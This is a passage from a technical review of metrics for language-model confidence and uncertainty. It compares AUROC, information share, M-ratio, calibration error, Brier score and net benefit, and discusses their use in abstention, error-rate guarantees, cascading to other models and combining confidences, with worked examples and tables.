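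|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the 95% intervals for Llama-3-Base (0.282 to 0.322) and Gemma-2 (0.135 to 0.170) are far apart, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. The rank correlation between accuracy and information share is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six, so the TriviaQA result is weak evidence that more accurate models have less informative confidence. The Natural Questions result is weak evidence against this. The study describes Gemma-2 as the least informative on both datasets, but in its table Mistral is lowest on Natural Questions.

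Varying the temperature allows a comparison within each model, because higher temperatures lowered the accuracy of all four. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, the information share varied by at most 0.027 for three of the models. For Llama-3-Base, it varied by 0.103, and the model's confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

Cacioli prefers the information share to AUROC because it accounts for accuracy. However, dividing by the entropy does not remove the effect of accuracy. If score B's proportions stay fixed, as in the earlier check on NAURC, its AUROC does not change, but its information share is 0.32 at 90% accuracy, 0.39 at 70% and 0.42 at 40%. Between the accuracies of Gemma-2 and Llama-3-Base, the information share changes by only about 0.01, far too little to explain the difference between 0.151 and 0.300. AUROC ranks the four models in the same order as the information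 share on both datasets.

### Accuracy gained by abstaining

Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy rises when a system answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about. The last two columns below compare this gain with the gain from a perfect ranking.

| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, confident half | Gain in points | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
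| Llama-3-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 | 47.8 | 55% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 | 41.6 | 59% |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 | 37.3 | 47% |

Across all four models, the information share and the gain have a rank correlation of 1.00. AUROC predicts the gain equally well, since it ranks the models in the same order. The paper's remark that Mistral benefits most from abstaining contradicts this correlation and seems to come from the earlier version.

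According to the study, differences in accuracy matter less here because each gain is measured within a single model. But the possible gain still depends on accuracy. A perfect ranking would put only correct answers in the more confident half, which would gain Gemma-2 37.3 points and Llama-3-Base 47.8. Llama-3-Instruct achieves a larger share of its possible gain than Llama-3-Base does. It is also the best of the three models for a system that answers half the questions, while Llama-3-Base is the worst despite having the largest gain.

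### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. In a typical experiment, a participant decides which of two kinds of stimulus appeared and then rates their confidence. The sensitivity index d′ measures how well the participant tells the two kinds apart:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of stimuli of the second kind that the participant identifies correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of stimuli of the first kind that they mistake for the second. The function z converts a proportion to standard deviations of a normal distribution. In the standard model, each stimulus produces a noisy internal signal, and d′ is the distance between the average signals for the two kinds.

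The same signal determines both the choice and the confidence, so an easier task also makes errors easier to notice. An ideal observer with no bias towards either choice can use the signal's distance from the decision boundary as its confidence. At a d′ of 1, this observer is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. At a d′ of 3, it is right 93% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.90. The observer uses all the available information in both cases, so the higher AUROC comes entirely from the easier task.

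Meta-d′ corrects for differences in accuracy between models. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if confidence uses all the information behind the choice and lower if some is lost. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also lists the difference, meta-d′ minus d′.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They stated their confidence on a five-point scale. Over the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. One pair of combinations shows the two metrics disagreeing:

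| Model and task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.805 | 0.695 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.668 | 0.773 |

DeepSeek has the higher AUROC, but Mistral's confidence reflects more of the information available to the model. AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed when models did the same task. Some of the variation in AUROC between tasks may also come from tied confidence scores, because the models used the full confidence scale only for the positive-or-negative task.

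### Why meta-d′ does not suit open-ended questions

The first version of Cacioli's four-model study also used the M-ratio, but Cacioli later withdrew it. An open-ended question doesn't involve two kinds of stimulus or a choice between two responses, so there is no separate d′ to divide by. The ratio can still be calculated by treating correctness as the stimulus, but then d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and their ratio should be close to 1 for any model. According to Cacioli, the remaining differences reflect only violations of the assumption that the scores of right and wrong answers have equal variance. Consistent with this, the M-ratios ranked the models in almost the same order as the ratio of the two spreads did, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

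Compressing a model's weights can change how topics rank on the M-ratio. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 TriviaQA questions, one with 16-bit weights and one with compressed weights. The four topics ranked in the same order on AUROC in both versions, but their M-ratio rankings had a correlation of zero. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio with compressed weights (0.606) and the highest with 16-bit weights (1.542), even though its AUROC was slightly lower at 16 bits (0.680 against 0.710). The M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, and all the d′ values were below 0.9. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any error in them. The study concludes that AUROC is safer for comparing topics when the number format may change.

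Servajean and Servajean accept that researchers can apply meta-d′ to open-ended questions by using correctness in this way, but warn that its assumptions may then fail. They recommend meta-d′ whenever a task has two possible answers.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used a simpler measure that avoids the ratio. They asked models TriviaQA questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer. They calculated d′ from the yes-or-no replies, counting a "yes" as a hit if the model's answer was right and a false alarm if it was wrong.

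| Model | Accuracy | Said "yes" | Reply matched correctness | d′ of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

Gemini's replies matched correctness most often, but its d′ is the lowest. If a model always says "yes", its match rate equals its accuracy, and all three models would have had higher match rates that way. This d′ corrects for the tendency to say "yes", as AUROC does by covering every threshold. Unlike the M-ratio, it doesn't correct for how hard the questions are for each model.

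### How better grading changed the order

The grading software in Cacioli's study originally accepted only exact or near matches with an accepted answer, so it often marked a right answer wrong when the model gave it inside a longer sentence. Checked against 1,200 human judgments, it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The corrected version also accepts responses that contain an accepted answer, which raised agreement with the human judgments from 76% to 86%.

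| Model | Accuracy, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Information share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 0.428 → 0.478 | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.292 → 0.300 |
| Mistral | 0.427 → 0.560 | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.328 → 0.206 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.543 → 0.584 | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.276 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.600 → 0.627 | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.143 → 0.151 |

Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and the model fell from first to third on informativeness. On Natural Questions, its informativeness score fell from 0.243 to 0.085, moving it from first to last. The other three models kept their order on TriviaQA, so the perfect inverse relation had depended on Mistral. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) had already cited the study for its "fully inverted rankings".

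The grading errors made Mistral's confidence look better than it was. This can happen if the grading software wrongly rejects wordy answers and those answers tend to have lower token probabilities. Low confidence scores then predict the wrongful rejections, and this raises AUROC as if the scores had detected real errors. Random grading mistakes would have pulled AUROC towards 0.5 instead.

The corrected results still contain grading errors. People checked another 630 answers from seven models and found that 18.4% of the answers the new software rejects are right. This rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Correcting for the average rate would raise Llama-3-Base's accuracy by almost 10 more points, about twice as much as its first correction. Cacioli warns against relying on small differences between models.

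### Pooling easy and hard questions

The formula for AUROC does not include accuracy, so removing half of the correct answers at random would not change its expected value. But models and test sets with different accuracy rarely differ in such a random way.

Take an easy dataset of 100 questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and a hard one of 100, of which it gets 30 right. The model gives every easy answer a confidence of 0.9 and every hard answer 0.3. Within each dataset all scores are tied, so AUROC is 0.5. If a researcher pools the datasets, there are 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones:

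| Pairs of a right and a wrong answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Right answer easy, wrong answer hard: right one higher | 90 × 70 = 6,300 |
| Both from the same dataset: tied | 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 |
| Right answer hard, wrong answer easy: wrong one higher | 30 × 10 = 300 |

The pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81. The score is also perfectly calibrated, although it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

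Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If λ is the fraction of pairs in which both answers belong to the same group, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, λ is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31, and the AUROC between datasets is 6,300/6,600, or 0.95.

Pooling questions from several datasets can reverse which of two confidence scores has the higher AUROC. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) compared two scores for the model MiniCPM-o 4.5 on four sets of questions about images and sound. One was the model's judgment of its own answer. The other measured how closely the steps of its reasoning were related to each other and to the input. On the pooled questions, self-judgment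 had the higher AUROC, 0.698 against 0.650. Averaged over the four sets, it was slightly lower, at 0.656 against 0.660. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that the model states higher confidence on the sets where it is right more often, which raises the pooled AUROC.

A group can also be a model's repeated attempts at one problem. Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal state after four tokens of reasoning to predict whether an attempt will succeed. The method's AUROC was 0.849 when all attempts were pooled, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than chance. In a larger collection of 192,000 attempts, a measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the attempt reached an AUROC of 0.873.

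Studies of agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, have the same problem. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found that a predictor based only on task difficulty could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.945, although its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.5. More than 99.93% of the pairs involved different tasks or different models.

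The size of the effect varies. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four token-based scores on five reasoning models. Every score was better at identifying questions that a model usually gets right than at picking out the right answers to a single question. The gap was large for GPT-OSS-20B, where the scores were near chance on the second task, but for Gemma 4-E4B they did fairly well on both. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared three detectors of false answers. On one dataset, their within-question AUROCs were close to the pooled ones, but on TruthfulQA one detector did noticeably worse within questions.

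A model's ability to recognize hard questions can help a system decide which answers to withhold. But an AUROC that depends on this ability also depends on how much difficulty varies within the test set. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), three token-based scores had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.89 on two sets of exam questions and 0.45 to 0.47 on a harder medical set.

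Which model has the more informative confidence also depends on the topics of the questions. In Cacioli's study, Llama-3-Base's confidence was more informative than Llama-3-Instruct's on history, arts, geography and science, but less informative on pop culture and sports. A test with enough pop culture and sports questions could rank Llama-3-Instruct first.

### Models that make different errors

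Asking every model the same questions removes differences in the question mix, but the models still get different questions wrong. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both get 50 easy questions right and 20 misleading questions wrong, all with a confidence of 0.9. The other 30 questions are obscure. The weaker model knows none of the answers to these and guesses with a confidence of 0.3. The stronger model knows 20 of them, which it gives with a confidence of 0.9, and guesses the other 10 with a confidence of 0.3.

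| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong answers at 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong answers at 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Information share | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The stronger model's confidence looks worse on both metrics, although both models assign the same confidence to every question the stronger one still gets wrong. It looks worse because the stronger model has learned the answers to questions on which errors were easy to detect. If it had learned the 20 misleading ones instead, its AUROC would have been 1. So higher accuracy can move AUROC in either direction. NAURC can't remove this effect, because it corrects for the number of errors but not for which questions the model gets wrong.

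The earlier version of Cacioli's study suggested that an accurate model's remaining errors may be near misses, which are harder to detect. The corrected version drops this explanation as unnecessary because the inverse relation has mostly disappeared. But Gemma-2 still has half the information share of Llama-3-Base on TriviaQA, and harder errors could account for some of that gap. Differences in how hard the errors are to detect could also account for some of LLaDA's better ranking on school maths.

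One test would compare the models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong. In the example, that leaves 50 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and both models have an AUROC of 0.67. Cacioli does not report such a comparison. Because the test would discard every question that only one model gets right, it could show whether confidence differs on shared successes and failures, but not how well either model detects all of its errors.

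## Which metric fits which use of confidence

Whether score A or score B from the 100-answer example is better depends on how a system uses them. If the system must answer 60 of the questions, 20% of its answers are wrong with A and 5% with B. Now suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and withholding an answer earns nothing. A system that treats the confidence values as accurate probabilities then earns 12 points with A and loses 20 with B. If someone recalibrates B first, the system earns 48 points with it.

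### Withholding a fixed share of answers

When reviewers can check only a fixed number of answers, that number determines the coverage, and the system needs a confidence score that ranks wrong answers lowest. The right metric is selective risk at that coverage. ECE is misleading here because A has an ECE of zero but leaves four times as many errors as B among the 60 answers. AUROC and AURC are safer, but they also depend on performance at coverages the system will never use, so they can rank the wrong score higher when two risk-coverage curves cross.

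*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports error rates in this form. The model got 7.31% of all 1,218 test prompts wrong, but only 2.56% of the 80% it was most confident about. The 243 answers withheld at that cutoff therefore contained 64 of the 89 errors. The 427 most confident answers (35%) contained none. The study gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures. Even if the researchers had fixed the 35% in advance, no errors in 427 answers would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

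### Guaranteeing an error rate

An organisation may instead set a maximum error rate and want as many answers as possible within it. Galil and colleagues recommend coverage at a required accuracy for this purpose, which is the largest share of questions the system can answer while meeting that accuracy on the ones it answers. In their study of image classifiers, one model could label 47% of ImageNet photographs with 99% accuracy.

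If the requirement is 95%, B covers 60% of the questions and A covers none. If it is 80%, both cover 60% with a simple threshold. ECE is misleading at the 95% requirement because A is perfectly calibrated but gives no answer a score as high as 0.95.

The true error rate can be higher than the measured one. B made 3 errors in 60 answers, but a true error rate of 12% would still produce 3 or fewer about one time in twenty. Ruling out a true rate of 5% at the 95% level takes at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. The answers must also be new, because a threshold usually looks better on the answers used to choose it.

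### Acting on a threshold set by costs

Let a right answer earn g, a wrong one cost L and a withheld one earn v. If the probability of being right is p, answering pays when

$$pg-(1-p)L>v\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L+v}{L+g}$$

With g = 1 and v = 0, the threshold is L/(1 + L), which is 0.75 for a penalty of 3. If withholding an answer loses half a point because a person then has to handle the question, v is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.625.

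The rule needs a probability, so a system can apply it directly only to a calibrated score. The table shows the points earned at three penalties. The last two columns use B's recalibrated confidences, which are 0.835 and 0.685 with one temperature and 0.95 and 0.325 with full recalibration.

| Penalty | Threshold | A | B, raw | B, one temperature | B, fully recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
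| 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 | −20 | 48 | 48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0 | −110 | 0 | 39 |

Both AUROC and ECE can be misleading here. Raw B has the higher AUROC but loses points at the two larger penalties. A has an ECE of zero and B rescaled with one temperature has an ECE of 0.213, yet rescaled B scores four times as many points as A at a penalty of 3. This is because its two confidences happen to fall on the correct sides of 0.75, which is all that matters for a single decision. At the other two penalties, the same confidences lead to worse decisions than full recalibration does.

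The direct metric is the number of points earned, divided by the number of questions. Researchers who evaluate clinical prediction models call this net benefit. In the notation of this example, with N questions and a threshold t,

$$\mathrm{NB}(t)=\frac{\text{right answers given}}{N}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{N}$$

The factor t/(1 − t) is the penalty that makes t the correct threshold. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10% in effect accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so each unnecessary biopsy counts one ninth as much as a cancer found.

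Net benefit also shows whether using a confidence score is better than using none. At a penalty of 1, A and raw B each earn 40 points, the same as the system would earn by answering every question.

Someone with labelled answers can also choose the threshold from the data instead of using the formula. Any threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 on raw B separates its two groups and earns 48 points at a penalty of 3. This requires only a good ranking, but they have to choose the threshold again whenever the penalty changes.

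### When the costs are unknown

If the costs are unknown or differ between users, one can plot net benefit against the threshold or average over thresholds. The Brier score is such an average. With ā for base accuracy,

$$\mathrm{Brier}=2\int_0^1(1-t)\,\bigl[\bar a-\mathrm{NB}(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

The term in brackets is the shortfall from an ideal system, which would give all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The factor 1 − t gives high thresholds little weight, so a shortfall at a threshold of 0.9 counts a fifth as much as the same shortfall at 0.5.

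This weighting can lead to the wrong choice for a particular user. A has a better Brier score than raw B, but at thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95, raw B withholds its bad group and scores points, while A withholds everything. If a wrong answer loses 14 points, raw B scores 15 and A scores 0.

The average is enough to choose between two scores when one has at least as much net benefit as the other at every threshold. This is true of fully recalibrated B compared with A. Log loss and other proper scores (those that give the best expected result for reporting the true probability) are also averages over thresholds, with different weights, so none of them can rank A higher. When the net benefit curves cross, the average is useful only if its weights roughly match how bad each kind of error is for users.

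### Passing questions to another model or a person

To save money, a system can let a cheap model answer first and pass its doubtful questions to a more expensive one. Suppose that the first model is right with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and that passing the question on costs c, measured in right answers. Keeping the first answer is worth p₁ and passing the question on is worth p₂ − c. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is therefore to pass a question on when

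$$p_2(x)-p_1(x)>c$$

If the second model is equally likely to be right on every question, this is a threshold on p₁, and a good ranking of the first model's errors is enough. Otherwise, relying on the first model's confidence can send the wrong questions to the second model. Suppose the second model gets 54 of score A's 60 confident questions right and 22 of its 40 doubtful ones, where the first model got 48 and 22. Sending the doubtful questions to the second model costs money and gains no right answers, while sending the confident ones gains six.

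Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which this can happen. The second model may be a specialist that does well only on some kinds of questions. Some questions may have such unreliable labels that both models perform at chance, so passing those questions to the second model is a waste. Or the questions may have changed since training, which makes the first model's confidence unreliable.

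Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much a confidence score adds. It compares passing on the least confident questions with passing on the same number at random, averaged over every possible share passed on. With two models of accuracy a₁ and a₂, the gain in accuracy is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_1-\tfrac12\right)-a_2(1-a_2)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

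AUROC₁ is the usual metric. AUROC₂ measures how well the first model's confidence predicts whether the second model is right. A high AUROC₂ is bad because the system then sends on questions that the second model also gets wrong. For the example with score A, AUROC₁ is 0.64 and AUROC₂ is 0.73, and the gain is 0.030 − 0.042 = −0.012. On average, using the confidence score to choose which questions to send on gives accuracy 1.2 points lower than choosing them at random.

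Bouchard tested the effect with answers from eight language models and simulated confidence scores. Every score had an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting whether the current model was correct. The scores first depended only on whether that model was right, then increasingly on how many of the other seven got the question wrong. The system could use up to three models in sequence, so AUROC₂ here concerns the answer that the later models return.

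| Dataset | AUROC₂, own correctness only | Gain over random, points | AUROC₂, most shared difficulty | Gain over random, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.79 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 5.3 | 0.89 | −0.1 |

The usual AUROC was the same throughout, so it could not have shown that the gain shrank on every dataset and became negative on three. The formula also explains why SimpleQA is so sensitive. The cheapest model gets 4.4% of its questions right and the best one 38.2%, so a(1 − a) is 0.042 for the first and 0.236 for the second, and AUROC₂ matters almost six times as much as AUROC₁.

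These simulated scores use the correct answers, which no deployed system has. Bouchard also trained real scores on numerical representations of the question and the first model's answer. One version predicted whether the first model was right, and another predicted how much the next model would improve on it. Two-model systems beat the best single model at the same budget by 5.3 points on TriviaQA with the first version and 7.2 with the second, and by 4.7 and 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Predicting improvement also worked better on MATH and SimpleQA, but not on MMLU. When both versions used only token probabilities, they differed by at most 0.6 points.

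Calibration matters less for routing than some work suggests. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) recommends calibrating first and then setting the threshold. Its system uses a small and a large model to extract camera settings from 75,000 photo searches. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the small model's score from 0.12 to 0.03, and the system cost 31% less than using the large model for everything, with slightly lower accuracy. Better calibration cannot explain the saving, because Kotte chose the threshold on labelled data and isotonic regression keeps the order of the scores apart from ties. Choosing a threshold for the raw score in the same way would have sent nearly the same searches to the large model.

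The saving also looks too large. The small model has to process every query to produce a score, but the cost formula counts only the large model's cost for queries sent to the large model. The reported costs imply that about 53% of queries were sent there. Adding the small model's cost for these queries reduces the saving to about 13%. Kotte did check the large model's accuracy on these queries and found it close to its overall accuracy (0.928 against 0.932), so ranking the small model's errors was probably enough in this case.

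The second model does not have to be stronger overall. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small classifier passed 7% of its cases on one dataset to a less accurate language model. The language model was right on 89% of these cases, compared with 83.4% when tested on all cases, and the combination did better than the classifier alone. The two models made different kinds of errors, and the system learned to send the language model cases it was likely to get right.

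The same reasoning applies when a person answers the questions a model withholds. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) used the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of doubt. Withholding the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning reduced Qwen3 235B's error rate from 3% on all questions to 1% on those it kept, although the method did not help OpenAI's o3. The rounded figures imply that Qwen was wrong on about 28% of the withheld questions, so a person who got fewer than about 72% of them right would make the whole system less accurate than Qwen alone.

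For agents, it also matters when confidence drops. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that asking for help is most valuable before an agent takes an irreversible step. An AUROC calculated over finished tasks can be high even if confidence drops only after the agent has taken that step.

For all these systems, the metric to use is the whole system's accuracy at a given cost, compared with its accuracy when it sends the same share of questions to the second model or person at random. Calculating it requires the second model or person to have answered the same questions as the first model.

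### Showing a probability to a user

Galil and colleagues note that in some tasks a model cannot abstain and must give probabilities that people can interpret. Only about a third of the answers that raw B shows a user with "90%" confidence are right, and AUROC does not measure this mismatch.

ECE detects miscalibration, but a display that shows 70% next to every answer would also score well if 70% of the answers were correct. The Brier score is a better main metric because it rewards both accurate and informative numbers. On it, recalibrated B scores better than A, and A scores better than raw B. ECE is still useful when computed separately for each kind of question, since a user who asks only about medicine gains little from a score that is calibrated on average over medicine and film trivia.

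Even a good Brier score does not show that confidence depends on the answer itself. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A confidence score equal to the chance of answering each question correctly had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. But it was the same for all ten answers to a question, so a user could not use it to choose between them. Testing whether confidence depends on the answer requires several answers to each question.

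### Combining confidence from several models

When a system compares or adds up the confidence of several models, their scales have to match. Suppose two models give different answers, one with a confidence of 0.80 on a scale like A's, where such answers are right 80% of the time, and the other with 0.90 on a scale like raw B's, where such answers are right 32.5% of the time. A system that picks the more confident answer will choose the second, which is less likely to be right. Each model's own AUROC is misleading here because it does not depend on the scale.

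Calibrating each model separately is not enough either. If two models give the same answer with confidences c₁ and c₂, and their errors are independent, the combined confidence is

$$c=\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}=\sigma(\ell_1+\ell_2),\qquad \ell_i=\ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$$

If two models agree, each with confidence 0.80, treating their errors as independent gives a combined confidence of 0.94. But if the second model makes all the same mistakes as the first, its agreement adds no information and the combined confidence should stay at 0.80.

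Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied this with 30 pairs of open models that answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. They calibrated every confidence before combining it, but the combined score was still overconfident because the models' errors were not independent. To correct for this, they multiplied the summed log-odds by a fitted constant. The median constant was 0.65, which would turn the 0.94 into 0.86.

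The constant reduced the ECE of the combined score from 0.100 to 0.055 with token-based confidence, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. AUARC changed by less than 0.002, so the assumption of independence had distorted the scale of the scores but hardly affected their ranking. Combining the models also improved the ranking. With token-based confidence on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised AUARC by 11 points over the better single model. A system that displays or acts on the combined confidence therefore needs a Brier score for that combined value, as well as for each model.

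### Whether every result needs a calibration score

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that researchers should report calibration with every benchmark result. They found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report had some. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method. Most benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong, so researchers would only have to collect a confidence score for each answer.

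Their paper contains no new experiments, but it gives several reasons. People tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident. In a chain of models, one overconfident mistake affects every later step. Researchers also use model confidence to grade other models and to select training data, often without checking it. The paper describes AUROC as "less interpretable and less useful for deployment" because AUROC stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences equally.

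The example supports them as long as nobody can change the scores. At a penalty of 3, raw B loses 20 points despite its high AUROC, and A earns 12. Most people who use a published model can't change the scores, because they see the text and the stated confidence but have no labelled answers with which to recalibrate it.

A developer who has labelled answers should choose B. With A, the developer can get at most 12 points, whatever increasing map or threshold they apply, while with B they can get 48. Judging by calibration error alone, the developer would choose A. They would also choose A by Brier score, unless they recalibrated both A and B first.

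One of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's arguments for calibration is about ranking. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and say that the calibrated one is more useful because its confidence shows which answers are wrong. But a model with the same accuracy that gives every answer 90% confidence is also calibrated, and its confidence doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. They acknowledge elsewhere that a constant score like this gets a good ECE.

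Their argument for reporting calibration is convincing, unlike their argument against AUROC. Two Brier scores would serve both groups, one before recalibration for people who must use the confidence as it is, and one after for people who can correct it. The recalibration map should be fitted on separate answers. In a large sample, A would score 0.195 both times, while B would go from 0.249 to 0.116.

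### Tests that state the penalty for errors

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target t in the test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This reverses the earlier calculation by choosing the penalty to fit the threshold. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. A model that follows this rule gets the best expected score at every target, so one test can use several targets.

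For a target of 75%, the penalty must be 3. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that the original preprint gives 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. The study tests open models with several versions of the rule. One states only the penalty, and another only the threshold. A third awards 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a mistake, which also makes answering worthwhile only above 75%. A model that applies the threshold should abstain on the same questions under all versions that imply the same target.

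*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies only the penalty and asks the model for its confidence, so researchers can check whether the model acts on the confidence it states. At a penalty of 3, a model with B's raw scores would state at least 90% confidence and answer every question, so it would pass this check but still lose 20 points.

The score on such a test is the net benefit of the model's own decisions, which is what a user would gain under those penalties. It does not show why a model did badly. A scored 12 because it ranked its answers poorly, and raw B scored −20 because its confidence values were too high. A third model might be less accurate or fail to follow the rule. Finding the cause still requires accuracy, AUROC and a calibration metric.

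### Choosing a metric

The table lists the metric for each use and what an evaluator needs besides confidence scores and marked answers.

| Use of confidence | Metric | Extra information required |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a fixed share of answers | Selective risk at that coverage | The share to withhold |
| Guaranteeing an error rate | Coverage at the required accuracy | The required accuracy, and enough new labelled answers to bound the true error rate |
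| Acting on known costs | Net benefit at the resulting threshold | The value of a right, a wrong and a withheld answer |
| Acting on unknown or varied costs | Net benefit over a range of thresholds, or the Brier score if its weights are suitable | The plausible range of costs |
| Passing questions to another model or a person | Accuracy of the whole system, compared with passing on the same share at random | The second model's or person's answers to the same questions, and the cost of asking |
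| Showing a probability to a user | Brier score, with ECE for each kind of question | The kinds of question that users ask |
| Combining several models | Brier score of the combined confidence | All the models' answers to the same questions |
| Choosing a score to recalibrate later | Brier score after recalibration | Separate labelled answers for fitting the map |
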